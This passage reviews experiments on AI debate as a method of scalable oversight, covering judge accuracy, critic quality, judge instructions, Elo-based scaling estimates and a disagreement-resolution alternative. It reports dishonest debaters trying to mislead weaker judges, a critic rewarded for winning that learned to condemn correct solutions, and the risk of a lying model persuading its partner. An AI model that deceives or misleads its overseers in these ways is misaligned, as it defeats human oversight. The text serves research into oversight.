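Five tests had no hidden text and covered subjects such as logic, mathematics and science. On these, GPT-3.5 did better with debate than alone (p = 0.037), and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference (p = 0.10). Gemma 7B did worse with debate, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging debates between copies of itself. Kenton and colleagues considered these last two judges less informative, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the arguments and Gemini 1.5 Pro had nothing to learn from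 debaters no more able than itself. The results for the other two judges suggest that debate helps a little or not at all.

The researchers also read 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly, 12 about logic puzzles and 12 about questions that test common misconceptions. In 11 of the puzzle debates, the judge made a logical error of its own. The losing debater had often pointed out the real flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge failed to use it. In the misconception debates, half the mistakes came from ambiguous wording that let the dishonest debater defend its answer.

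When the first debater could choose its answer, it chose correctly 88% of the time on questions with a hidden text. Judges in consultancy, who heard only that debater, mostly agreed with it, so they were more accurate than judges who also heard an opponent. Debate was still much better at exposing wrong answers.

### When the critic can tell right from wrong

Elasky and colleagues looked for a way to predict when debate would help a judge who can see everything. In their debates, Alice writes a solution and Bob decides whether to agree with it. Both then argue for their positions, and the judge rules on whether the solution is correct. The alternative, open consultancy, leaves Bob out. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning.

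The table shows the gain in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate and how often the judge did its own checking. The checking figures, listed for consultancy and then debate, come from a sample of correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 points | 99%, then 98% |
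| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points | 88%, then 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points | 100%, then 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 points (not significant) | 82%, then 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67%, then 53% |

In the three successful pairings, Bob was better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge was after reading only the solution. In the other two, he was slightly worse or less than one point better. Bob was better at checking solutions than at writing them in all five pairings, so that alone wasn't enough for a pairing to succeed.

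The judge also had to check Bob's objection. In the two unsuccessful pairings, judges often stopped checking the code once Bob had spoken and just summarised what he said. Neither condition was met in these pairings, so the data can't show which matters more. With only five pairings, it is also hard to rule out that more capable models are better at debate in general.

Most of the improvement was in recognising wrong solutions. The F1 score for wrong solutions rose by 21 to 25 points in the successful pairings, compared with 4 to 7 points for right ones. The reward gap also widened by 0.26 to 0.29, so the gains don't depend on the quirk in macro-F1. Debate would have looked less useful under plain accuracy, with a gain of 7.6 points instead of 14 on the first programming pairing.

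All of the benefit came from Bob's first message. Judges who saw only that message did as well as those who saw the full debate, and the two groups gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. Replacing Bob with a second consultant, who wrote and defended a separate solution, did not help on programming and made the weaker Qwen judge worse.

In the successful pairings, judges who heard Bob scored within three points of his own macro-F1, so a developer could have got nearly the same verdicts by asking Bob directly. That would be fine if Bob reported what he believed, and he had every reason to, because he was free to agree with Alice and had not been trained to win. In the experiments where the critic was rewarded for defeating Alice, he learned to condemn correct solutions too. The results show that a weak judge can use an honest reviewer's help, but they don't show that it could resist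 a dishonest reviewer.

The team also tested debate on mathematics, where it beat consultancy in two of three pairings. In one of the two, which used the gpt-oss models, the judge scored 0.750 when it read only the solution, 0.746 after a debate and 0.682 after consultancy. Debate did better there because consultancy lowered the judge's score, while debate left it almost unchanged.

Elasky and colleagues left mathematics out of their main experiments because a correct final answer doesn't show that the debate was good. In one trial debate, Alice misread a problem about giving sweets to 25 students and answered 300, and Bob approved the answer after checking her arithmetic. Another debate would count as a success under a score based on final answers because Alice's answer was right, but Bob had accepted the most important step of her argument without checking it.

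A faulty answer key can also distort the comparison. Elasky and colleagues reviewed 1,140 tasks from BigCodeBench, a popular programming test, and found problems with 57% of them. One task required a value for every day in a range, including the first and last. For 1 to 10 January that is ten values, but the automatic test accepted only nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten, and the judge correctly approved them, so both approvals were scored as mistakes. Such errors harm debate more than consultancy, because a critic can win by truthfully saying that a sound program will fail the test.

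### Separating the debate from the judge's instructions

The result of comparing debate with consultancy can also depend on the judge's instructions. Elasky and colleagues tested this by reusing the transcripts from the first programming pairing and changing only the judge and its instructions.

The original instructions told the judge to work through an example before deciding and to treat Alice's defence of her own solution as biased. The judge could reject the solution only if it had a specific input on which the solution failed, and it was to lean towards accepting when in doubt. The simpler version left all of this out. The table shows the macro-F1 scores.

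| Judge | Instructions | Consultancy | Debate | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 | 2 points (not significant) |

About half of the original 14-point gain came from instructions that hurt the smaller judge under consultancy. The researchers looked at debates in which the judge rejected a solution that both Alice and Bob said was correct. The judge had often invented a counterexample and got the arithmetic wrong. The instructions were meant to make it more careful, but they gave it more opportunities to make mistakes.

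The remaining seven points are better evidence for debate itself. They largely disappeared when the larger Qwen model was the judge, because it could find most of the errors without Bob. Debate scores barely changed in any of the four cases, so with a good critic, a weak judge did about as well as a strong one. Debate adds little for a developer who already has a judge as capable as the debaters.

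Simpler instructions are not always better. With the gpt-oss judge, removing the same text lowered macro-F1 by 2 to 7 points in every format, although the 2-point drop under consultancy was not significant. Part of the drop may have come from formatting, because the judge produced more verdicts that the software couldn't read. Kenton and colleagues had also tested telling judges to reason step by step before answering, which made the judges less accurate or had no effect. The researchers suspected that weak judges were relying on their own reasoning and ignoring better reasoning from the debaters.

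Changing the debate and the instructions at the same time would make it impossible to tell which caused a gain. Neither team tested how judges should treat unanswered claims, which was the main disagreement between Demski and Christiano. Testing this on existing transcripts would take few resources, though it would not show how debaters adapt to each rule.

### Wider gaps in ability

Oversight is hardest when the debaters are far more capable than the judge. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how performance changes with this gap in ability. They used Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. A 400-point lead means winning about 91% of the time. Each model had a general ability rating, taken from a public leaderboard, and separate ratings for judging and debating.

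The debates lasted three rounds and used 20 questions from each of four tests. On three of the tests, more capable models were better judges, but more capable debaters were no better at misleading the judge. On the fourth, which had simple yes-or-no questions, general ability made little difference in either role. Engels and colleagues found this promising because it suggests a good judge could remain effective against very persuasive debaters. But both debaters became more capable together, so the liar always faced an equally capable honest opponent. More capable judges also answer more accurately without a debate, so their better judging doesn't show that debate helped.

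They then estimated what would happen in a chain of oversight, in which a trusted model judges a slightly stronger one, which judges the next. For a total gap of 400 points, the chance of success was 51.7% with debate and between 9% and 14% in three other oversight games, such as finding hidden flaws in code. Debate's lead means little, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. The models in the experiment also spanned only 274 points, so the estimate for 400 assumes that the trend continues beyond that range.

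### Letting the debaters settle the disagreement

If a weak judge can't decide between two strong arguments, the models could try to resolve the dispute themselves. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (July 2026) tests this. Two models answer a question separately. If they disagree, each looks for the crux (the premise or step that divides them) and then either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They have up to five turns before a judge reads the exchange and gives the final answer.

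The researchers used 620 graduate-level questions on which exactly one of the two models was initially right. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, both much weaker than the models they judged.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate with fixed sides | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from both models | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Better of the two models alone | 64.6% |

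The new method beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of test, judge and models, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. Debate did very badly, considering that one of the two answers was always right and a judge could have scored 50% by guessing. Judges did better when they read each model's arguments separately, which suggests that the back-and-forth confused them.

The gain came mostly from taking the decision away from the judge. The models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, then accepted their shared answer at least 99.5% of the time, whether it was right or wrong. It therefore did very little of the verification the researchers describe, and the 62.1% figure mainly measures how often the two models settled on the right answer. Always believing the better model would have worked slightly better on average, but a developer would need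 to know which one that was.

For one pair of models, the researchers compared judges of different strengths. With the weakest judges, disagreement resolution was 6.3 points ahead of debate, but it was about 3 points behind with stronger judges, who could apparently learn something from the conflict. These results and those of Elasky and colleagues suggest that debate is most useful to judges of middling strength, who can check an objection once someone raises it but are unlikely to find it themselves.

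The researchers also assumed that both models were honestly looking for the truth. They argue that dishonest models would defeat either method, but debate is meant to protect the judge from a liar. In disagreement resolution, if a lying model persuades the other, nobody is left to point out the lie to the judge. The models were a poor safeguard against this because they usually reported high confidence even when they adopted a wrong answer or refused to give one up. Researchers could measure how often a liar persuades the other model by instructing one to defend a false answer while leaving the other free to change its mind.
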